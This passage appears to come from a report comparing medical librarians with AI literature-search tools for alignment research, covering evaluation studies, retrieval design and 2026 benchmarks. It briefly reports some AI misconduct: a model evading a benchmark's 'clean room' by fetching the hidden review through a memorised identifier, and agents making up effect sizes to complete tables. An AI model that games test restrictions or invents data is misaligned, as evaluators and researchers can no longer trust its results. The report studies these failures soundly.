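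It therefore found nothing it could use from NIH's informationist programme, which by then had been running for 12 years. The programme had been evaluated, but mostly by asking people what they thought. Robison and colleagues interviewed selected members of the NIH groups that used the service. They valued the informationists' quick access to information and said that the informationists saved researchers time, found obscure sources and gave useful training. They also reported using the library more, though in some cases only through the informationist.

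These interviews are good evidence that people liked the service, and they can explain how it might save time. They cannot show how much time it saved, because the study had no comparison group and nobody timed the work. The programme's own staff did the study to explore their role, and they described it as a basis for fuller evaluation.

After its first eight informationist grants, the National Library of Medicine awarded 11 more in 2014 and 11 in 2015. Each of these later teams had to evaluate what its informationist added. *Assessing the National Library of Medicine's Informationist Awards* combined a survey of the scientists who led the projects with a focus group of the informationists. Experiences were mixed but largely positive. Informationists appeared to help most with storing, planning for and organising data, and with literature searching. Many also felt they had become real research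 partners.

However, the informationists found it hard to assess their own impact. There is usually no comparable project without an informationist to measure against. Informationists also help with data and other tasks, so the effect of their help with literature searches is hard to separate. And a researcher who has never done a particular search can only guess how long it would have taken. Davidoff and Florance had wanted people to abandon the idea if pilot projects showed no significant benefit, but these evaluations could not have shown that the benefit was zero.

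The Ontario design would solve part of this problem. A research group could send all its literature requests to a specialist and randomly withhold a quarter of the replies, or delay them by two weeks. It could then compare how long researchers spent on each question and what they found. Even a small group might make a hundred requests in a year, although withholding replies could set the group back if one of them would have changed a project.

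Libraries still rely heavily on user surveys. *Enhancing patient care* (Martin, Grinstead and Linden, 2026) surveyed people who had requested literature searches from the library of Providence, a US health system with 51 hospitals. All the respondents said the service had saved them time. About 35% put the saving at one to three hours, 29% at four to six hours and 31% at more than seven.

These figures probably overestimate the time saved. Only 237 of the 1,048 surveys came back, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, the figures are accurate only if people would otherwise have done the searches themselves. If they would have attempted only 40.5% of them, as in Ontario, a reported saving of five hours would average about two. The survey is also weak evidence about research teams, since only 17 respondents described themselves as researchers. Martin and colleagues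 used the results to argue for continued spending on library staff, which is reasonable for a library but makes independent measurement more valuable.

### The quality of systematic reviews

Many more studies examine whether librarians improve the quality of literature work. Most compare published systematic reviews that had a librarian with reviews that did not. Meert, Torabi and Costella (2016), in *Impact of librarians on reporting of the literature searching component*, scored reviews from 20 leading journals of children's medicine on how many of 14 elements of good practice each reported, such as searching specialised databases and including a diagram of how the authors selected studies. They then asked the reviews' authors whether a librarian had taken part.

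| Librarian's role | Reviews | Average score out of 14 | Average number of databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 6.61 | 3.5 |
| Consultant | 56 | 7.25 | 4.9 |
| Team member or co-author | 25 | 8.40 | 8.0 |

The difference between having a librarian on the team and having none was statistically significant, but the difference for consultants was not. The gap was especially wide for printing the full search strategy, which lets readers repeat the search. Eleven of the 25 reviews with a librarian on the team did this, compared with 13 of the 105 without one.

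Other fields show a similar pattern. Meert and colleagues report that, in a study of general internal medicine reviews by Rethlefsen and colleagues (2015), those with a librarian as co-author complied better with eight of 13 official standards for searching. In dentistry, *The effect of librarian involvement on the quality of systematic reviews* (Schellinger, Sewell and colleagues, 2021) covered 913 reviews, only 23 of which had a librarian as co-author. Readers could have reproduced the search in 69.6% of those 23, compared with 48.8% of the reviews that mentioned no librarian. With so few librarians in the sample, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

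The main problem with all these comparisons is confounding. A team that recruits a librarian is probably also more likely to work at a university with a good medical library, to know the guidelines for systematic reviews and to have time to follow them. Such a team might have written a better review than other teams even without the librarian. Reviews with librarians do tend to appear in journals that other researchers cite more often. This may be because stronger teams recruit librarians, but librarians could also help a review get into a better journal.

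Reviews with a librarian as a team member may have scored higher than those with a librarian as a consultant because a more involved librarian does more good. But teams willing to make a librarian a co-author may also be more careful in general. Meert and colleagues found that reviews with and without librarians were about equally likely to say they had followed a reporting standard, at 15% to 18% in every group. This makes it less likely that reporting standards explain the difference in scores, but it doesn't control for funding, experience or care.

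Librarians probably also look less useful than they are because published reviews often fail to mention their help. Brunskill and Hanneke (2022), in *The case of the disappearing librarians*, looked up 209 reviews whose registered plans had mentioned a librarian, and only 28% had a librarian as co-author. A study that relies on published credits will therefore count some reviews that had a librarian's help as having had none, which shrinks any real difference between the groups. Meert and colleagues reduced this problem by asking authors directly, but only 38% replied.

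### Better reporting and better searching

The scores are also limited to how fully a review team described its search, so a poor search described in detail can score well. Meert and colleagues did not judge the quality of the search strategies, and their scores do not directly measure recall.

Without knowing which searches had involved a librarian, Schellinger and colleagues rated the 452 that a reader could reproduce. The average overall rating was 3.5 out of 5 for searches by teams with a librarian co-author, 3.4 when the review only acknowledged a librarian, and 2.8 when it mentioned none. These ratings were subjective, but the blinding makes them more credible.

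The detailed results were less favorable to librarians. The searches with a librarian co-author had fewer mistakes in subject headings, but they more often left out relevant everyday terms or included irrelevant ones. They also had more errors in database syntax. Schellinger and colleagues think this may be because librarians write more complicated searches. Only 16 of the searches had a librarian co-author, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

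If they are real, they matter for alignment, which has no standard subject headings. Finding papers there depends on guessing synonyms, which takes knowledge of the field and its vocabulary. A librarian new to alignment would need time to learn both, and might at first do worse than the researcher at this task.

### Librarians as peer reviewers

A randomised trial can avoid the confounding, and researchers ran one at three medical journals, *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine*, publishing the results in 2025. It covered 400 manuscripts of systematic reviews and similar articles that the journals sent for peer review between January and September 2023. All went through the usual process, but the journals also invited a librarian or information specialist to review the methods of a randomly chosen half.

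The researchers then compared the first revised versions of the manuscripts. The share with adequate reporting of the search was 4.4 percentage points higher in the librarian group (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7). For the risk of bias in the search, the difference was 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −13.7 to 14.6). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second interval is wide enough to include a substantial improvement or deterioration.

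The clearest difference was in rejections. The journals rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 23.8). This fits the survey results in *Librarians as methodological peer reviewers for systematic reviews*. Only a quarter of the librarians surveyed said they had reviewed such manuscripts, and those reviewers overwhelmingly recommended rejection or revision.

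The trial is weak evidence against putting a librarian on a research team, because an invited peer reviewer sees the work only after the authors have run their search, screened the results, extracted the data and written their conclusions. If the reviewer points out a missing synonym, the authors have to repeat much of that work to fix it. They can more easily improve the description of the search, or persuade the editor that the omission doesn't matter. A librarian on the team would have suggested the synonym before anyone screened a paper. The trial also tested the effect of inviting a librarian, so any declined invitations would have reduced the measured effect.

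The rejections also complicate the comparison. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the researchers could assess only the manuscripts that came back after revision, 76 in the librarian group and 90 in the other. If the librarians affected which kinds of manuscript the journals rejected, the remaining manuscripts in the two groups were no longer comparable.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each group starts with 200 manuscripts, of which 80 (40%) have sound searches. In the group without librarians, editors reject 70 manuscripts without regard to the search, leaving 130, of which 52 (still 40%) are sound. In the librarian group, editors reject 70 in the same way, plus another 28 that all have poor searches. That leaves 102, of which the same 52 (now 51%) are sound. The librarians would seem to have improved the searches by 11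 points, even though no author changed anything.

Selection could also hide a real improvement. The manuscripts with the worst searches had the most to gain from a librarian's advice, and editors rejected them before the authors could act on it. The trial cannot show which of these effects was larger. It does suggest that librarians influenced editors' decisions more than authors' revisions. If the rejected reviews were worse, rejecting them helped the journals' readers, but it did not speed up the authors, who had to start again at another journal.

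### The cost in librarian hours

Putting a librarian on a team from the start takes more of the librarian's time. In *It takes longer than you think*, Bullers, Howard and colleagues (2018) asked medical librarians how long they had spent on their most recent systematic review. The 105 usable responses averaged 30.7 hours, with a median of 22 and a range of 2 to 219.

| Task | Average hours | Median hours | Longest |
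|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing the team | 3.9 | 2 | 50 |
| Developing the search | 8.4 | 5 | 100 |
| Adapting it to other databases | 5.4 | 3 | 75 |
| Documenting the search | 3.0 | 2 | 20 |
| Delivering the results | 4.3 | 2 | 40 |
| Writing up the method | 1.8 | 1 | 26 |
| Teaching the team | 3.8 | 2 | 33 |

Some librarians also helped with screening, removing duplicates or retrieving articles, which took 2.2 hours on average. These times are estimates from memory, and Bullers and colleagues found no standard time that a library could use for planning. Librarians with more years of systematic review experience spent about as long on the core work of searching and writing as others did, and slightly longer on interviews and teaching. Bullers and colleagues suggest that the experienced librarians had learned the importance of settling the question first.

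Thirty hours is little compared with the rest of a systematic review. An older estimate by Allen and Olkin, cited by Bullers and colleagues, put the average meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies' results) at 1,139 hours. On that basis, a librarian adds less than 3% to the total labour, and a better search could easily save that much time. If it returns 1,000 fewer irrelevant papers, and two people would each have spent a minute rejecting each one, the team saves 33 hours of screening.

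Most alignment projects need something smaller than a systematic review. A specialist preparing a reading list could skip much of the work of documenting the search and adapting it to several databases. They would still have to conduct the interview and develop the search, which together averaged 12.3 hours in the survey. This is less than the two working days that the earlier example allowed for an extra search before a 26-week project. Under that example's assumptions, a specialist would make up that time by preventing duplicated work, even if nobody read any faster. But the studies of librarians measured time, satisfaction and the reporting of searches, and none counted how often a librarian found a paper that stopped or changed a research project.

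## How do AI literature tools work?

Most AI literature tools search a collection of papers, pick out the passages that look most relevant, and give them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Each step passes on only part of what it receives, and later steps rarely recover a paper that an earlier step dropped.

An alignment researcher who is about to hire people to rate chatbot answers might ask a tool, "Do raters' instructions affect how often they prefer an answer that endorses a false claim?" The answer would depend on the tool's design. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source system for answering scientific questions. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse.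 Elicit, a commercial service, works differently from both.

### The index

A tool's index is the collection of papers it can search. OpenScholar's index holds the text of 45 million open-access papers, the latest from October 2024. Asai and colleagues split the papers into 234 million blocks of 250 words and attached each paper's title to its blocks. Elicit's 138 million papers come from the databases Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex. When Elicit can't access a paper's full text, it uses only the title and abstract. PaperQA2 relies on outside indexes. It sends keywords to services such as Semantic Scholar, tries to fetch the text of the papers they return, and skips any it can't get.

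Suppose a paper on personalised chatbots includes a side experiment comparing two sets of rating instructions, but its abstract doesn't mention it. If the paper is behind a paywall, Elicit and OpenScholar will have at most the abstract and PaperQA2 will have nothing, so all three would miss the experiment.

Paywalls limit AI literature tools less in alignment than in medicine, because most alignment papers are free to read. A bigger gap in the tools' coverage is the work that alignment researchers publish only as blog or forum posts. Elicit's paper search leaves out non-academic publications, although its research agent also searches the web.

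A tool that indexes only text will also miss results that appear only in figures. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Removing one component made only a modest difference, though many researchers thought it was key to the system's success. The original paper showed this result in a figure but not in the text. PaperQA3, the successor to PaperQA2, can read figures and tables as well as text.

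### Matching words and matching meaning

Keyword search works well for exact names, such as the HH-RLHF collection of ratings, but it misses papers that use different words for the same thing.

Semantic search gets around this with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. In an example from OpenAlex, a query about predicting drug toxicity from molecular structure finds papers on "computational toxicology" even though the query contains neither word.

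Tools usually compare two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

Suppose vectors had only three numbers, and the rater question became (2, 1, 2). A passage on sycophancy in human ratings might be (2, 2, 1), and a passage on instructions for labelling photographs might be (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have a length of 3. The sycophancy passage scores (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89, and the photograph passage scores (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44, so the tool would rank the sycophancy passage higher. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number has a clear meaning by itself.

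A high score shows that a passage is on a similar topic, but the passage may not answer the question. A suggestion that someone study rating instructions could score as high as a report of the actual experiment. Embedding models also tend to do worse on subjects unlike their training text, which is why Asai and colleagues trained theirs further on scientific papers. This is a risk in alignment, where researchers often coin new terms. A model trained before anyone proposed "complacency" as a name for sycophancy may match the word to papers about careless workers.

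Each method catches things the other misses, so some tools combine them. PaperQA2 adds a short keyword vector to each embedding, and NVIDIA describes a newer version of the system that indexes text for both kinds of search.

### Rewriting the question

Keyword services often handle long questions badly, so tools use a language model to turn the question into short queries. For the rater question, these might be "annotator instructions sycophancy" and "preference labelling guidelines bias". This can solve the synonym problem if the model includes the terms researchers use for the behaviour.

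Rewriting a question as a search query can change its meaning. In a test of search services, Elicit had a model rewrite "Are astronauts in higher risk for developing cancer?" for Google Scholar, and the model produced "astronauts cancer risk space radiation". The question didn't mention radiation. It is a sensible guess at the cause, but adding it could lower the ranking of a study that only counted cancers among astronauts.

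How a tool ranks search results also affects which papers it finds. For each rewritten query, OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited results from Semantic Scholar. This helps it find established work but makes it more likely to miss very recent papers.

### Reranking and choosing passages

The first search has to be fast, so it compares the question with passage vectors that the developers computed in advance. The embedding model never processes the question and the passage together, so the search may give a high score to a passage about instructions to chatbots when the researcher wanted instructions to raters.

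A reranker can correct this because it processes the question and one passage together. But it is too slow to use on every passage. At 1,000 passages a second, it would take 65 hours to get through OpenScholar's index, so tools rerank only a shortlist. OpenScholar's shortlist has at least 100 passages and sometimes over 1,000. According to Elicit's *AI search for researchers*, language models review the 1,000 papers that rank highest in the first search.

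PaperQA2 takes the 30 passages closest to the question and has a language model summarise each one and score its relevance out of ten. Only the best summaries, 15 by default, go into the final answer. Each passage is about 2,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each summary is 200 to 400, so the tool can draw on far more text than if it used whole passages.

Reranking cannot recover a paper that the first search missed, and losses compound at each stage. If the index contains 90% of the relevant papers, the first search finds 80% of those, and the reranker keeps 90% of what remains, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%.

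Selecting passages also removes the context that the rest of the paper provides. A model could easily report Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figure of +10.6 points as a measure of sycophancy if it received the passage containing the figure but not the one explaining that the figure covers all agreement. OpenScholar uses at most three passages (about 750 words) from each paper, which leaves room for more papers but makes this kind of mistake more likely.

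### Following citations

PaperQA2 can also search backward and forward through citations. It starts from papers with a passage that scored at least eight out of ten. By default, it then looks for papers linked to at least a third of them and keeps up to 12 in each direction.

Skarlinski and colleagues describe a search through the references of six papers. One reference appeared in four of the papers, five appeared in three, 29 in two and 428 in only one. By default, the tool would drop the 428 and keep 12 references, made up of the six that appeared in at least three papers and the six most-cited of the 29.

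In 45% of these searches, the tool had only one starting paper, so every linked paper passed the overlap test and the tool ranked them by citation count alone. A famous paper on RLHF would rank above a little-known experiment on rating instructions. Citation searching is also poor at finding work in a separate field. If survey researchers had tested how instructions affect agreement, but their papers and alignment papers didn't cite each other, PaperQA2 could find their work only through a keyword search.

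### Writing with citations attached

A language model that writes from memory can invent a reference, because a plausible author, title and year are easy to produce. The Allen Institute for AI says in *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems still do this. Retrieval makes the problem much easier to prevent. PaperQA2 labels each source with a key and prompts the model to cite only those keys, so a simple program could catch any citation that does not match one.

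Checking that a paper supports the sentence citing it is harder than checking that the paper exists. Skarlinski and colleagues looked at 23 unsupported statements in encyclopedia-style gene articles that PaperQA2 had helped write. Twelve contradicted the cited sources, went beyond them or had no support in them. Another ten were probably right but had a citation that was wrong or too broad, and the last was trivial.

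OpenScholar tries to catch such problems by having its model criticise its own draft. The model writes up to three comments, searches again if a comment identifies missing material, and revises the answer. It then checks that every claim that needs a citation has one, and fills any gaps from the passages it has retrieved. In this last step, the model is looking for a passage to fit a sentence it has already written, so it may choose one that is on the right topic but does not support the claim.

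Models can also fill gaps with what they learned in training. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists this among the main risks of using language models to summarise research. For example, a model might have learned in training that raters favour agreeable answers, and attribute this finding to a paper that only tested instructions. PaperQA2 reduces this risk by instructing the model to reply "I cannot answer" when the passages are insufficient. But someone may have done the relevant experiment even if those passages don't contain the answer.

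### The deep research agent

The simplest tools run the steps once, in a fixed order. A deep research agent can repeat them and choose what to do next. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that designs are converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe the loop formally. The agent has three possible actions:

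A = {web_search, web_fetch, stop}

A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent uses these actions to build up an evidence pool, D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. When it stops, the model writes a report, r, from the question, q, and the pool:

r = f(q, D)

For the rater question, the agent might search for "rater instructions sycophancy", open a promising paper, and find that it uses the term "annotation guidelines" instead. The agent could then search for that term, add the new papers to the pool, and keep searching until it judged that it had enough evidence. A tool that searches only once could not use what it learned from the first paper. When Skarlinski and colleagues forced PaperQA2 to follow a fixed sequence, it answered significantly fewer questions correctly. They attribute the difference to the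 unrestricted agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers it had found.

Yu and colleagues define a good report as one that is grounded in the evidence pool, consistent across sources and complete enough to answer the question. A report could do well on all three criteria and still omit the best experiment on rating instructions, because the criteria don't cover papers that the agent never found.

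They also classify the ways an agent can go wrong even when its tools work. The examples here apply these categories to the rater question.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ineffective queries | The agent keeps searching for "rating instructions" and gets pages about film ratings |
| Skimming | It reports a result from a search snippet without opening the paper |
| Neglected evidence | It opens the right paper but ignores the experiment on instructions |
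| Rabbit hole | It spends ten steps reading about how much to pay raters |
| Stopping too early | It finds one experiment and writes the report, although there are four |
| Neglected contradictions | It reports a positive result and leaves out a failed replication that it also found |
| Unsupported synthesis | It has no effect size for one study, so it makes one up to complete a table |
| Goal drift | The report becomes a general survey of sycophancy |

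The most common failure depends on the agent. On 100 research tasks, a GPT-5 judge found goal drift in 51 reports from one agent and seven from another, but the second agent made unsupported claims in 80 of its reports. Both agents use models that are now old, so the difference between them matters more than the exact numbers.

### Stopping rules and context limits

An agent has no count of the relevant papers it has missed, so it needs another criterion for stopping. PaperQA2's instructions are to answer once it has "five or more pieces of evidence from multiple sources", or after a few attempts. This suits the questions its developers tested it on, most of which had an answer in a single paper. If a researcher wanted all 50 papers on a topic, stopping after five would give a recall of 10%.

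PaperQA3 drops the rule and lets the model decide when it has enough evidence. How well this works depends on the model. Yu and colleagues gave two models the same search and fetch tools and the same 100 web search tasks. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 tasks, and MiroThinker-30B on one. But MiroThinker overlooked evidence it had already retrieved on 18 tasks, compared with two for GPT-5-mini, so searching longer doesn't ensure that a model uses what it finds.

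Looking further down the list of results usually increases recall. In Elicit's test on biomedical questions, the first ten results contained 39% of the expected papers on average, and the first 200 contained 71%. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent's window has to hold the question, the evidence, the model's reasoning and often a draft of the report.

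Agents can make room by summarising what they have read, but the summary may leave out something that becomes important later. For example, an agent might summarise a paper as "raters preferred agreeable answers" and drop the wording of the instructions. If it later finds a paper with the opposite result, it may no longer have the detail that explains the difference. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan's LongCat team, 2026) identifies this problem and adds that early findings can steer later searches and narrow the range of views an agent considers.

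Their system divides the work to avoid this. Several planning agents search independently, and the system combines their proposals into one plan. A separate agent with its own context window then researches and writes each section, and editing agents fix overlaps and contradictions. But the plan cannot change once the section research has begun, and the editors can use only facts already in the draft. If all the planners overlook rating instructions, the report will probably omit them.

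### Choosing between the designs

| | OpenScholar | PaperQA2 | Elicit's paper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access full text, plus abstracts and web results | Only papers with full text it can obtain | Full text where accessible, otherwise abstracts |
| First search | Embeddings, keywords and a web search | Keywords, then embeddings within the papers found | Embeddings, with some weight on citations and date |
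| Reranking | A trained model scores each passage | A language model summarises and scores 30 passages | Language models review 1,000 papers |
| Citation checking | The model reviews its draft and adds missing citations | The model may cite only the sources supplied | The user can check a citation for each sentence |

The tools therefore suit different requests. PaperQA2 is a reasonable choice for "Has anyone tested whether rating instructions affect sycophancy?", because the answer could be one result deep inside a paper. Elicit is better for collecting every paper on sycophancy in human ratings, because it considers far more papers and lets the user screen them with plain-language questions. OpenScholar repeatedly drafts and revises its answer, which suits a request for an overview.

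The newer versions are more alike. Elicit now has an agent, and PaperQA3 covers more than 150 million papers and patents. PaperQA3 also checks whether a paper has been retracted or comes from a predatory journal (one that charges authors but does little or no real peer review). White and colleagues added this information because language models tend to treat any source they are given as reliable. Even a real citation that fully supports its sentence can point to a paper that is wrong.

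## How well do AI tools find and summarise papers?

In tests published in 2026, AI tools found from 3% to 80% of the relevant papers. Most of that variation comes from what the testers counted as relevant and which papers the tools could open. Experts have mostly found the tools' summaries accurate but disagree about how useful they are.

Results on AI models also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size. A literature tool's score therefore means little unless we know which model the tool used.

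### Finding the papers an expert would cite

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested search tools by giving them the topic of a published survey and counting how many of the survey's references they found. It covered 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey had a diagram dividing up its field, and the test used the papers that belonged in the diagram, about 53 per survey.

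The best of seven deep research agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of these papers, or about 11 per survey. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each. Precision was low too. Even for o3 and Grok, only about 29% of the papers they listed were in the survey.

OpenAI released o3 in 2025, so Zhang and colleagues retested with three newer agents and a more neutral description of each topic. The highest recall was 25.1%. The newer agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, and the agent with the highest recall had a precision of 16% or less. A researcher using it would have to reject at least five papers for each one that the survey's authors had chosen.

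A survey's reference list may not be a fair standard. Survey authors decide where their topic ends, and an agent given only the topic's name has to guess. The scoring also counts any paper published after the survey as a mistake, even if it is better than the ones in the survey. In 119 of 504 runs, the agent found the survey itself but got no credit for it, although a researcher could have opened the survey and seen the entire reference list.

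A second expert would not score 100% either. As an invented example, suppose any expert would cite 30 of the 53 papers, and the other 23 are a matter of taste, chosen from 100 reasonable candidates. A second expert who also picked 23 of the 100 would match about five of the first expert's choices by chance, for a recall of 67%. If that is the realistic maximum, o3 found about a third as many of the papers as an expert would. Scoring against one expert's list makes the agents look worse than they are, but it probably does not explain most of the gap between their scores and 100%.

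Experts also disagree about how to organise papers. Zhang and colleagues gave models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 all the right papers for a survey and asked them to build its diagram of categories. On one measure of how papers are grouped, the models' groupings matched the surveys' more closely (36%) than two human annotators' groupings matched each other (23%). But the models' diagrams were flatter, averaging at most four levels of categories, compared with nearly five in the surveys. When pushed to add levels, the models broke the field into fragments.

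### Searches with a known answer

A search for one particular paper is easier to score. For *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had experts in more than ten sciences write 103 search tasks with checkable answers. They kept a task only if annotators with a search engine had failed to solve it in ten minutes. The models tested date from late 2025 or earlier.

| Task | Number | Gemini 3 Pro without search | Gemini 3 Pro with search | OpenAI Deep Research |
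|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record in a scientific database | 39 | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| Identify a paper from a vague description | 32 | 12.5% | 53% | 44% |
| Supply a paragraph's missing references | 14 | 14% | 49% | 60% |
| Compare many papers in a table: cells correct | 18 | 16% | 24% | 30% |
| The same tables: whole rows correct | 18 | 7% | 11% | 19% |

Search helped most with vague descriptions, such as those a researcher might give of a half-remembered paper. Finding the right paper half the time is useful here, because people had already tried these tasks for ten minutes and failed, and a researcher can usually recognise the right paper.

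The results for tables are more worrying. OpenAI Deep Research filled in 30% of the cells correctly and got fewer than one row in five completely right. Someone using it to compare sycophancy experiments by model, sample size and effect would have to check almost every row.

Tang and colleagues give OpenAI Deep Research the highest overall score, 49%. However, its plain average over the 103 tasks is about 36%, below the 40% for Gemini 3 Pro with search. The scores for each type of task are therefore a safer guide than the ranking.

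### A test against a 102-article review

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test, compared AI tools with a whole literature review on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. For that review, researchers had collected 102 articles containing that exact phrase. Only 18 discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, and the rest mentioned it in passing.

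In July and August 2026, five tools searched for articles containing the phrase. Two were coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on the user's computer and can use its web browser. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used.

| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
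| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |

Together the tools found 57 articles. Gemini's stated total was 35, but it named only 16, so it may have found some of the articles missing from the combined count. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 most important articles. Their precision was perfect, since every article they named was in the review. The agents in TaxoBench had much lower precision because they had to predict what an expert would consider important, while these tools only had to check whether a phrase appeared.

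Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran the two coding agents with the same prompt before and after logging in to the University of Manchester's library. Codex got 42 articles before and 82 after, and Claude Code got 15 and then 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where each agent got 53 of the 62 articles after the login.

The login got the agents past blocks on automated requests as well as paywalls. Articles from the American Meteorological Society are free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site let Codex in, and Codex found eight. The login removed both barriers at once, so the test cannot show how much each one mattered.

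Websites often block automated reading. When Yu and colleagues ran one set of general web searches with an older model, MiroThinker-30B, these blocks stopped 392 of the 4,666 steps.

Some articles were hard to find for other reasons. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar searches full texts and returned 183, but it interrupted both coding agents with tests meant to block bots. Wiley supplies many older articles in the journal *Weather* as scanned images, which text searches cannot read. Partly for such reasons, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

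Few alignment papers are behind paywalls, so an alignment group would gain less from a library login, but sites would still block some of its AI tool's requests. A tool can miss a free paper or forum post if the site blocks bots, and the user will see only that the tool didn't find it. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend asking the tool which sites blocked it, which would reveal some of these gaps.

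### Judging and quoting articles

In the next stage, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (which used Gemini 3.5) and asked each to build a table with one row per article. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth. But of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing, Claude Code classed 40% as in-depth discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%.

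How much labelling errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the labels. A researcher who used Claude Code's labels to decide what to read would read 52 articles instead of 102 and miss none of the important ones. But if they described the field using Codex's labels, they would report that 84 articles studied the Spanish plume in depth, when only 18 did. In alignment, a team could decide not to work on a barely studied question because the same error made it look well covered.

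The tools were also uneven at identifying one technical detail, a weather feature called a prefrontal trough. Seven of the articles described it. Codex found one of these. NotebookLM found six but also reported the feature in 33 articles that the original review had not marked as having it.

Copying text was much easier. Codex supplied quotations from 100 articles and Claude Code from 101, and every quotation matched the article word for word. NotebookLM altered the wording of quotations from seven of its 101 articles.

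### Summarising medical evidence

A summary can contain only true statements and still miss the main finding. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured both the correctness and the coverage of AI answers, using more than 9,000 systematic reviews from Cochrane, which produces the standard manual for medical reviews. They turned each review's objectives into a question and compared the AI's answer with the review's own conclusions.

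Their software splits both texts into single facts. Precision and recall then apply to facts instead of papers:

precision = (share of the AI's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the authors' conclusions that the AI's answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the review supports four, contradicts one and does not mention the other five. Precision is the share of facts supported (0.4) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.36. If the authors' conclusions contain six facts and the answer covers two, recall is 0.33 and F1 is about 0.35.

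That is close to the best score among the eight frontier models and research agents tested, an F1 of 0.337 by o3-deep-research. That score does not mean that two-thirds of its statements were false. In the example, the review contradicts only one fact in ten, and the five it does not mention could all be true.

The score comes from what Jung and colleagues call a "clean room". An agent with normal web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusions, so the clean room hides Cochrane's website, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, web pages containing that word, and search results published after the review. The agent has to draw its own conclusion from the remaining studies. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around this at first by requesting a review from another database using an identifier it had memorised.

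F1 was 0.020 to 0.172 lower in the clean room than with open access. The clean room is unrealistically strict for everyday medical questions, since a user would want the tool to find the existing review. It is closer to alignment research, where many questions have no existing review to copy.

Public tools with access to the reviews did not do very well either. Jung and colleagues tested several, including Google's AI Overview and the medical service OpenEvidence, and the tools' F1 scores ranged from 0.361 to 0.522. The tools often left out findings and sometimes contradicted the review. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, because an answer can lose points for choosing different details. The labels are also uncertain, since two doctors who judged whether reviews supported the AI's facts agreed on only 69% of them. The language model that did most of the scoring agreed with the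 doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

### When experts compare AI and human writing

Other tests measure which text experts prefer. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience writing AI papers compared pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. Excluding ties and pairs where they rated both drafts bad, they preferred the AI draft to the human one in 208 of 904 comparisons (23%).

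Zhao and colleagues turned the results into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. The last column shows this share for the best AI system on each criterion.

| Criterion | Human drafts | Best AI system | Expected AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1787 | 1633 (GPT-5.2) | 29% |
| Citations that support the claims | 1566 | 1537 (GPT-5.2) | 46% |
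| Structure | 1503 | 1322 (GPT-5.2) | 26% |
| Suggestions for research | 1522 | 1323 (Sonar Deep Research) | 24% |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 (GPT-5.2) | 22% |

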